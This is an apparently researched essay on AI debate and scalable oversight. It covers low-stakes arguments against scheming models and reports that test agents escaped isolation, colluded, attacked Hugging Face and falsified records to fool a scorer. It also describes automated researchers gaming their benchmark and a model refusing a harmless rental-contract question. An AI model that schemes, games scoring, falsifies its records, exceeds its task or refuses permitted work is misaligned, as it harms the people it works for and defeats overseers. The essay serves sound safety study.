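In reply, UK AISI proposes never ending the training, so a schemer that waits for it to end would wait forever. Debaters argue about each answer and each action in the datacentre, for instance whether an action is the right next step for the research question. Every k steps, developers update the model using the same reward as before. The forum argument that even a schemer must argue as convincingly as it can on most inputs also relies on pressure from continued training.

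The weak point of that argument is the word "most", because training can remove a behaviour only after it occurs. A scheming model could still act on the one input where correction would come too late.

The sketch takes its definition of a low-stakes setting from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost. Then ρk limits the damage that the agent can do before the next update. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, can be kept to the order of

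ρ × k × √T.

Making a hundred times as many decisions then raises the limit only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls. If a single decision could lose everything at stake, ρ is as large as that total, and the formula does not rule out that loss.

The agent must also be unable to interfere with training. Replying to a sceptic on UK AISI's post, the author agreed that the agent might tamper with the learning process inside the datacentre or persuade people to abandon the set-up.

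Research papers leaving the datacentre get a more thorough check. Developers train another version of the model to look for false claims, hold several debates about the paper, and use it only if it passes them all. If each debate misses a false paper 20% of the time, five independent debates would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But all five may miss it if its false claims depend on a mistake that the judges share. Questions about untrue claims also might not catch a paper that misleads with true ones.

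### How many bad actions a disaster takes

If 1 output in 10,000 is bad, a million outputs contain about 100 bad ones. If each wastes a researcher's afternoon, the company loses 100 afternoons and would probably still consider the agent a great success. But if one irreversibly releases a dangerous system, the other outputs don't make up for it.

The sketch assumes the worst about each error because nobody can tell where the judges fail or what a scheming agent would do in those cases. It then argues that effective sabotage takes several bad actions, such as faking data, running a misleading experiment and hiding both in the write-up. The developer has to show that the agent is very unlikely to take that many bad actions in one run.

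To see how much this helps, suppose the million outputs are actions in 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, and that errors occur independently.

| Bad actions needed in the same run | Chance in one run | Chance in at least one of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 3 | About 1 in 6,500 | About 14% |
| 5 | About 1 in 13 million | About 1 in 13,000 |

If a disaster requires five bad actions instead of one, the same error rate makes it a small risk rather than a near certainty. But this assumes that errors are independent, and a schemer's would not be. All 100 bad actions could fall in the same run with the average still at 1 in 10,000, unless the debates catch the first few and the next update comes in time to prevent the rest.

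Resetting the datacentre should prevent sabotage from building up across runs, but UK AISI notes that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of one model might also work towards the same end without communicating, because they reason alike. Each paper could then contain a slightly misleading statement that matters only when combined with the others. The author who answered the comments called the low-stakes argument a rough placeholder and the weakest part of the sketch, but thought other security measures might make it hold for a while.

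When tests tempt current models to cheat, they also try to far more often than 1 time in 10,000. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger thezvi, cites tests by the same British institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%. The rate per action in ordinary work could be much lower, because each test involves many actions and ordinary work may offer less temptation. Still, a developer could not assume that it is as low as the argument needs.

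### Settings in which one error is fatal

UK AISI accepts that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. For a system to have only a 1% chance of producing any bad output in a million, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million outputs without an error, checked by judges able to recognise one.

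The paper suggests two ways to extend the argument. The first is to train on candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. The agent would propose many actions and debates would evaluate them, so a bad proposal would do no harm unless it was chosen. According to the paper, this might keep the error rate from drifting but would not fully solve the problem of irreversible damage. The debate could still approve the very candidate that the judge is wrong about.

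The other idea is to get more out of the evidence already required. Ruling out exploration hacking may require a way to find situations in which a model would behave differently. Developers could then train the model on those situations before using it. The paper also suggests that a proven low error rate would be good evidence that the model's goals are close to the intended ones. It adds that human judges may judge severe errors more accurately than minor ones.

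People may be more likely to notice a plan to poison a city than a faulty statistical test. But the low-stakes argument assumed a schemer that takes harmful actions in cases where judges fail. Such a schemer would also have a low error rate until it acted. The authors say they are far from confident in these ideas.

### Models that want high scores

A model can be dangerous simply because it pursues a high score, even if it has no secret long-term plan. Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures on AI risk in November 2026. According to the introduction by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that republished the lectures, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.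 Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make an AI takeover "something like a coin flip", though he stresses that any such number is subjective.

A correct training signal should help more directly with a score-seeking model than with a schemer. If only correct answers earn a high score, a score-seeking model has an incentive to give them as long as someone is scoring it. The model becomes dangerous when changing the score is easier than doing the work.

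Shah and his fellow commenter disagreed about how far the effects of a flawed signal spread, but neither cited measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a later test by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, reported in August 2026. They deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated on many graded tasks. On tests without grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

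The effects of bad training can also spread much further. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The two experiments used different kinds of bad training, so they don't show how much damage flawed scoring usually does. But the Anthropic result suggests a problem for the debate safety case. Continued training scores everything the agent does, so a model that behaves badly when it expects a grade would have a reason to behave badly all the time, and accurate judges would matter even more.

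### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested many agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

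Within hours, the agents had found answers that the scorer would probably have accepted. They held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would also read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had not solved the task as intended. Many then looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter those records. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

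Before these findings, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* had interpreted the attack as a search for the answers, and as a clear case of an AI system pursuing goals it had acquired by being trained to succeed. The later evidence corrects the account of the immediate motive but fits the broader interpretation, since the agents were still trying to get a passing score. It does not show how training produced that aim. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder reports that their organisation had already asked companies to investigate how training and use produce such motives.

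The incident is also evidence about collusion. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. This casts some doubt on the argument that each debater will expose the other to gain a reward. But the agents could all benefit from a trick that worked for everyone, whereas one debater's gain is the other's loss. The incident shows that current agents can cooperate on a large scale and take individual risks for the group, but not that they would do so when their rewards are opposed.

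According to the 80,000 Hours summary, Christiano believes the attack developed much as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says such incidents have done very little damage so far, but warns that more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might cause irreversible harm.

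### Whether better oversight would have helped

Basic supervision could have stopped the attack sooner, without a new theory of debate. thezvi's blog post *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* reports that OpenAI ran the test without meaningful supervision and took more than a week to notice what had happened. Many of the agents' messages openly discussed ways to cheat, so anyone who read a few could have seen that something was wrong. OpenAI also had earlier warnings, since its models had regularly broken out of their test environments before. This weakens the hope that people will fix flawed training once they see milder failures.

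The number of messages was still a problem, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and the investigators needed AI help to read them. Scalable oversight in its older sense, supervision that takes less human time, would be useful here. AI monitors could have passed suspicious actions to a person and used debate for the difficult cases. But the monitors would have needed accurate records, and the agents were trying to falsify theirs.

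Better oversight during training might have addressed the cause, if the models had learned that cheating is rewarded. A critic could point out when a solution passes the test without doing the task. If the task is impossible, the judge would also have to reward the agent for saying so. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic largely stopped the trained model from exploiting its judge, which gives some support to this approach. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models.

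However, the agents kept cheating even though they thought the scorer was stricter than it was, and they tried to defeat the check they expected. This fits Christiano's warning that penalties can teach a model to cheat more cleverly. It is one incident, and models that had received accurate scores from the start might have reacted differently. It still suggests that developers should improve the scoring before a model learns to chase scores, rather than rely on a better judge to correct the model afterwards. They also have to keep the scoring process out of the model's reach, which debate can't do for them.

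## Check whether overseeing the first AI alignment researchers is enough

Most objections to debate grow stronger as the overseen system becomes more capable relative to its judge. Defenders reply that oversight may only have to work on AI systems about as good as people at alignment research, because those systems could then work out how to oversee their successors.

### Building the researcher first

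OpenAI's Superalignment team announced this plan in 2023, aiming to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing training methods would not work for superintelligence. The team later disbanded, and Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he still doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes the field can do the "much easier" task of building a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

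Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic on the "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave, examined the plan in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls the plan's target an "alignment MVP", meaning an AI system that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term that Leike applied to alignment in 2022.

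Carlsmith argues that people should aim for an alignment MVP before superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research, so building an alignment MVP cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and get its help with the rest, and if they could not, they might still manage the MVP. He adds that everyone assumes AI systems will take over more and more of the work of making AI more capable, so it is natural to plan for the same in alignment.

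This shows that the indirect route is at least as promising as the direct one, but both could fail. Carlsmith accepts that people may be unable to build an alignment MVP, or that an alignment MVP may be unable to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The remaining options would be to never build superintelligence or to enhance human researchers first, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. He supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would take too long.

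Collman doubted that AI systems could greatly speed up alignment research while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith expects that any system able to take control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. He notes that rogue systems would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves, presumably to keep control of their successors. If he is right, AI systems that can do expert alignment research will arrive no later than systems that can take control. But the plan works only if they arrive early enough to finish a lot of work first, and his argument doesn't show how much time they would have. They could also be dangerous during that time.

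People could stay involved after such a system first exists. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the later stage at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Until then, AIs could keep doing research while people evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem. Debate could help people during this period. After hand-off, AI judges would have to maintain the standard themselves.

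Each generation of AI systems would then have to align the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of ten generations has a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a 99% chance each time, it is about 90%. The real chance might rise with each generation because later systems are better at alignment work, or fall because they have more capable systems to align.

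### Judging the research and judging the researcher

People can judge whether to trust an AI researcher by evaluating its output or the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook written by professors. A reader can evaluate the output by checking the equations, or evaluate the process by finding out how the professors work and whether they had any reason to mislead. Most real judgements mix the two, and readers who can't follow the equations have to rely more on the process.

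Scientists usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, so they don't check every detail. They have much less evidence that an AI system is trying to do so, since its training may have taught it to flatter its evaluators or cheat on tests. They would therefore have to check its work more closely for faults. Judging alignment research is hard even when humans produce it, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is good.

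Debate could help with both kinds of evaluation. Debaters can argue over the claims in a model's finished paper. During training, developers can use verdicts on earlier papers to reward honest work, which gives people some evidence about the process. But these checks are not independent if they use the same judges. If the judges make a systematic error, the model could learn during training to use a bad kind of argument, and the judges could then accept that argument in a finished paper.

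Carlsmith sets scheming aside at first, because the plan can fail without it. A model might cheat on its evaluators' tests or produce work they don't know how to assess. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. A company might not put enough effort into adapting a model to the job. A scheming model might also sabotage its research or hide how capable it is.

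Research is easiest to judge when the task has a score, because anyone can see whether a new method raises it. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong. He calls this empirical alignment research and is fairly optimistic about automating it, since people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He worries more about conceptual research, such as an argument about which goals a superintelligence would keep, because the main way to check it is for people to think about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check.

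His solution is to automate the empirical work first and use a huge amount of it to improve the tools for judging the rest of the research. AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on debate, on how training changes a model's behaviour, or on ways to detect scheming. That order seems right, but somebody still has to decide what the experiments imply for systems more capable than those tested. That is a conceptual question, and an automated researcher could get it wrong even after doing every experiment correctly.

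The difficulty of judging work is also an obstacle to automating other sciences and AI development itself. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this because it means companies will spend a lot on solving the problem. But mistakes in other fields may matter less, and the solutions may come too late in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Work on making AI more capable also has clearer measures of success than much alignment research, so it may be easier to automate.

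### An experiment with nine automated researchers

Anthropic tested how well AI agents can do alignment research when their results can be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the experiment, which used nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong training, a form of scalable oversight in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

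The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, the models had to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(student trained by the teacher − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

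As an invented example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that recovers 0.23 of the gap brings the student to 64.6%. One that recovers 0.97 brings it to 79.4%, almost as high as with correct labels.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own isolated workspace. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

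The comparison favors the agents. Two people working ten hours a day for a week would put in 140 hours, less than a fifth of the agents' time. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. And the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and adjust their methods to the test, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge essentially turned the final test into practice material. The figures show that cheap agents can make fast progress on a problem whose solutions can be scored, but they don't show how much better the agents are than people at research.

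People had also pointed each agent in a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without hints still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their performance, because it stopped them from trying a quick test before a long experiment.

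The tendency to settle on the same ideas is a concern for the larger plan because thousands of copies of one model may explore fewer possibilities than their number suggests, and may overlook the same flaw when they review each other's work. Carro and colleagues found that identical AI judges on a panel were poor at correcting each other. Different starting points helped Anthropic's agents search more widely, but the study didn't test whether they also made the agents better reviewers.

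### How the agents gamed the task

The researchers had tried to make the task hard to cheat on. They kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces and removed patterns from the data that might give answers away. The agents found several ways around this, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
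- On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and found that some groups contained more correct solutions.
- Agents trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one.
- Agents worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the score went up. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

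Running the code was cheating here, although it would be a sensible way to check a program in ordinary work. The programs stood for work that people can't check, so researchers learn nothing about supervising such work from a method that depends on running them. An agent can therefore get a correct answer in a way that makes the research worthless, and a judge who looks only at the answer would miss this.

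Patching the environment led to new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing the methods on harder problems didn't reliably expose the tricks, because those problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method on entirely new datasets. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating, and concludes that people must inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

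People could do that here because the methods were still understandable. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to keep their work easy to follow. Debate might help with this, since a debater whose case the judge can't follow should lose. But the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment favoured long critiques, so a judge's approval doesn't always mean an explanation is clear.

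### Beyond the original task

Wen and colleagues also tried the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. That method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for programs.

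The researchers found no clear benefit at production scale. When they applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, performance improved by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong, corrects them using the strong model's own leanings, and trains the student on the corrected labels. On the production data, these leanings were too weak to correct much.

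Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method recovered only 0.78 of the gap on the original task, well below the best result. So nobody had shown whether the best method works at production scale. The researchers tried only one simple way of asking the model for its beliefs and suspect that a better one might help. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data, a serious limitation if the aim is to align systems that don't exist yet.

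Anthropic says the problem it chose was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective measure of success. The same caution applies to its August 2026 follow-up on ten alignment failures. If researchers can measure a failure, an agent can try many remedies and see which one reduces it. But a remedy may lower the measured rate by teaching a model to hide the failure. Researchers also can't score an agent on removing a failure that nobody has noticed.

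The hope is that success on measurable problems will help with problems that can't be measured. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, Anthropic could use it to train them to evaluate research that has no score, such as a plan for a new project. The study did not show that any of the agents' methods works that widely. It also did not cover scheming, since the weak teacher made honest mistakes and the student had no hidden goal.

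Debate would ideally help people to evaluate this harder research. A research note from November 2026 tested whether debate helps to spot sabotaged research and found little or no gain. Spotting sabotage is closer to overseeing an automated alignment researcher than marking mathematics is, so the result is a reason not to assume that the gains in mathematics will carry over. This is a single note, and a different protocol or a better judge might do better. But there is little direct evidence that debate can do what the plan needs, and this early result is discouraging.

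### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues think that the slowest part of alignment research will no longer be having ideas and testing them, but designing evaluations that people can trust. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share p of the work can go s times faster, and the rest can't go any faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

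Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project would take people 20 years. AI agents do 80% of the work a hundred times faster, and people do the other 20%, evaluating the results, at their usual speed. The project then takes just over four years, only 4.8 times faster than with people alone. Making the agents a thousand times faster than people would save less than two months. If better oversight instead cut the human evaluation from four years to one, the project would take about 14 months, 17 times faster than with people alone.

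This is a strong argument for research on scalable oversight because it applies even if the oversight is only as accurate as careful human review, as long as it takes less human time. Whether AI systems can exceed the tenfold limit that Collman expected may depend largely on how much of the evaluation people can safely delegate. Delegating evaluation to methods that miss sabotage would also save time, but it would speed up bad research.

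The experiments also suggest a limit to this benefit, because judges gained most when the critic was better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones. If an AI researcher is only as good as its human judges, debate might save time without making their verdicts more accurate. But real models have uneven abilities. A system could match top experts overall while being far better at finding bugs and worse at choosing problems, and debate could still help judges with the tasks it does better than they do.

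### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the best-known sceptics about aligning superintelligence. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and used the height of a raised hand to show how much they disagreed. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records that Yudkowsky first said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled high disagreement.

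Yudkowsky's claim is partly about institutions, so excellent AI researchers would not be enough to answer it. A company would also have to recognise a correct result among many persuasive ones, accept unwelcome findings and stop if no method was good enough. Better oversight could help with the first, but it would do little about the other two, which depend on the people in charge.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. It argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that only an aggressive policy response can prevent the catastrophe.

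Their statement also gives a reason to doubt that people will have much time with human-level researchers. AI systems often pass through the human range quickly. In Go, they went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If alignment research followed this pattern, people would soon no longer be able to check the systems' work.

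Go differs from alignment research because its rules decide who has won and a program can play itself millions of times. Progress may be slower where people have to judge the results. But AI systems may then advance fastest at tasks that can be scored automatically, such as programming and hacking. They could then become dangerous before they become good at the parts of alignment research that depend on human judgement.

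Yudkowsky also objects that any AI able to solve the alignment problem may already need aligning. In earlier discussions, he asked whether a system that solves scientific problems has a goal-oriented mind inside it, which takes up smaller problems because solving them serves a larger aim. This creates a difficulty for debate, because debaters that really try to win may look for every way to do so, including manipulating the judge, while debaters that don't try may never find the original arguments that hard research needs.

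Carlsmith would reply that the first researchers don't have to be superintelligent and may not be schemers. They have to match top experts, who pursue goals all the time without trying to take over the world. The April experiment offers some support to both sides. The agents made real progress on a research problem while being far less capable than the AIs Yudkowsky fears most. They also looked for ways to raise their score without doing the task, although nobody had told them to.

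### Irving's answers

Irving disagrees strongly with Yudkowsky about how hard the problem is, but he doesn't claim that anyone has solved it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that no scalable oversight method now in use definitely works at scale. He thinks the large AI companies all rely on some mixture of training a model's character, having models help to supervise themselves, and watching them closely. He said this could work but seems "very dicey", and he knows of no strong argument that it will keep working all the way to superintelligence.

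His main worry is that all the reassuring evidence comes from models trained in settings that people still understand. He expects models' behaviour to change abruptly in some way as they pass human level, and doesn't know whether the change would be for the better. He recalled arguing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, his co-author on the original debate paper and now head of Anthropic. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable.

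Irving's doubts come partly from his work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind developed around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they later trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that they may generalise better but thought people were relying on this too much. He mentioned that Claude Fable, a recent model, had refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook his question for some kind of cyberattack.

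The same doubt applies to handing over alignment research. A model might do honest work on experiments that people can check and then go wrong on conceptual questions that they can't, much as Sparrow went wrong when the team asked for poems. Carlsmith's plan includes this kind of shift, because it starts with empirical research and then moves on to the rest. A good record on the empirical work would be only limited evidence of how the model would do afterward.

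Irving also rejects one reason for thinking that the first automated researchers would be safe. According to Reed, Shah once argued that developers will mostly train models on tasks that take a week or at most a month, so training would never teach a model to take over the world, which takes longer. Irving replied that a plan lasting years can be split into parts that each take less than a week. A model could spend one week writing the plan and then carry out the parts one at a time, correcting mistakes as it went. It might still plan too poorly over long periods to succeed, but training on short tasks doesn't guarantee that.

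Irving's response to Yudkowsky's pessimism is to seek evidence about systems that nobody can test yet. He co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that studies the alignment of superintelligence, to do this. AI companies mostly study the most capable models they have. Resolution wants to add small experiments designed to reproduce a specific obstacle, and mathematical models of what a superhuman system could do. If this works, Resolution could tell a company that one training method fails on that obstacle and another succeeds, and support the claim with a proof or an experiment. The company would then have to make the successful method work on its own systems.

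Obfuscated arguments show why this could be useful. Barnes discovered them in debates between people, and theorists could then describe the obstacle exactly and look for protocols that avoid it. Irving says there is still no good solution. In a forum comment, he hoped for more debate experiments with people and for datasets designed to trigger the problem. Current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours, so experiments with current models can't show how the problem would affect superhuman debaters.

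This approach is most convincing when it rules a protocol out. If a protocol fails in a simplified model that favours it, nobody should trust it with a real superintelligence. Success in the same model is weaker evidence, because the model may leave out whatever would make the protocol fail in practice. Negative results would also help with Carlsmith's problem of judging conceptual research, because a proof of failure is easier to check than an expert's opinion, though they would not make the institutions Yudkowsky discusses more willing to act on them.

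### Christiano's odds and the time available

Christiano expects people to need a lot of help from AI systems, and he isn't confident that they will get it in time. Patel, summarizing their November 2026 conversation, says Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours, introducing Christiano's lectures that month, says that none of the proposed fixes for models that cheat to get high scores is reliable yet.

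Several unreliable approaches could together be more reliable than any one of them. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they all failed for the same reason, the chance would stay at 40%. The abrupt change that Irving expects past human level could cause this, because character training, debate and monitoring all rely on evidence from less capable models. Christiano's main job is to lead the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. A plan that would fail for different reasons could be very useful even if it is unlikely to work.

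He also thinks there may be very little time. He told Patel there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He expects such systems to be much better than people at almost everything, and says people would have very little chance of controlling them. He put the risk that AI takes over within the year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions. These are one person's judgements, though he has worked on alignment for many years.

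There are signs that AI systems are already speeding up AI development. In papers filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI #193*). Companies list many possible risks in such papers, so the warning is not a forecast, but it does suggest that the period in which people can still check research done by AI may already have begun.

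A short period makes the plan less likely to work. In the earlier calculation, even the project with much better oversight took 14 months, and Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives in only a year. Carlsmith warns that a company could have a trustworthy AI researcher and still fail for not giving it enough time, computing power or staff. He therefore considers restraint in building more capable systems extremely important, though he also wants people to try very hard to automate alignment research.

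Christiano would like AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His reason, quoted by Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that somebody might steal a dangerous system that a company had delayed for safety's sake. The delay would then gain little time for alignment research by people or AI systems. Asked about the right time to slow down, Irving answered "Now". He thought any company would find it hard to slow down alone, but guessed that an agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough.

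## Ask whether the work would happen anyway and whether it does harm

Research on debate lowers the risk only to the extent that it changes what would have happened without it. Suppose a non-profit finds a better way to train AI critics three months before the large AI companies would have found it. Those three months could matter a great deal if somebody builds a dangerous system during them, but otherwise they matter very little. If nobody else would have found the method for a decade, the non-profit can take credit for nearly all the harm the method prevents.

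### What companies already use

Companies have good reasons to improve oversight themselves. A model that drafts contracts or designs experiments sells better if its training rewarded good work, which requires a way to tell good work from bad. A commenter on *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* expected the researchers who make AI more capable to look for superhuman training methods as soon as the problem became tractable, because a profit-maximising company would be unreasonable not to. The commenter saw no need for alignment researchers to develop these methods first, except perhaps on specific subjects such as human wellbeing.

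Published training methods fit this prediction fairly well. For work that has no answer key, training relies largely on labels from human experts and ratings from language models, as Elasky and colleagues report. A newer tool is the rubric, a checklist that a language model uses to grade each answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

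reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w_K × s_K,

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. With invented weights, an answer to a question about chest pain might earn 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for naming the likely causes and 1 for plain language. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on such checklists clearly beat training on a single overall rating, and that it reduced the need for large judge models. A company that adopts rubrics may therefore get better supervision at a lower cost.

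Researchers have also begun to train the graders. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score sample answers, and a smaller grader learns to reproduce their median score on each criterion. Using the median keeps one model's odd score from skewing the result. This can bring a cheap grader closer to the level of the best existing models, but the grader also learns any mistake that most of them share. Those shared mistakes are the ones that matter most for overseeing a system more capable than any of them.

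*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes automated red teaming, in which AI systems search for situations where the model responds unsafely or unhelpfully. Google uses these failures to improve its training data. OpenAI similarly used critic models to look for faults in ChatGPT's training data.

None of this is debate, and there is no known public report of a developer using debate to train a released frontier model. Companies keep much of their training secret, so one may have done this without disclosing it. The nearest documented case is the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a research run rather than a product.

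Google DeepMind intends to go beyond rubrics. Its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes "amplified oversight", its name for scalable oversight. The aim is a training signal as good as one from a person who understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. Whatever Google's own safety researchers do towards this aim would also happen without an outside donor's money.

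### Why companies might stop at a cheap version

Debate training costs more than ordinary training with an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues had to cut each learning step to a quarter of its size to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so the model took longer to reach its peak. Using separate models would keep the players from interfering with each other's learning, but it would double the memory required. Debate training improved results by about two percentage points, and a company could reasonably decide to spend the money on a better judge instead.

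Elasky and colleagues recommend a simpler alternative, a single critique followed by a verdict, because it captured most of the benefit in their tests. Companies will probably adopt something like this wherever it improves a product. But in the DeepMind experiment with the weakest judge, accuracy held up best when Alice could also rebut the critique. The simpler version omits this rebuttal, which may be the part developers will need most when their models are much more capable than the judges.

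The DeepMind team also tried two simpler remedies without a critic. One showed the judge two solutions side by side, and the other made the model set out its solution in numbered steps. Both did worse than the baseline. An engineer who only wanted to improve a product might well have tried these first and given up, so safety research can find things that routine product work would miss. A company might eventually have tried a trained critic too, though nobody can say how much later.

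### The work that no product needs

The argument that companies will do the research anyway is much weaker for research that doesn't improve a product. The ratings below are rough judgements of how much a company would gain commercially from each kind of research.

| Kind of research | Commercial value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI critics and rubric graders | High | They make models better at tasks where customers notice mistakes |
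| Training models to debate | Uncertain | It costs more, and the measured gain is small so far |
| Studies of human error | Some | Companies want reliable raters, but have less reason to study how people judge systems far more capable than themselves |
| Tests for obfuscated arguments | Low | They reveal failures that customers can't detect either |
| Proofs about debate | Low | They concern idealised debaters, and competitors can read them for free |

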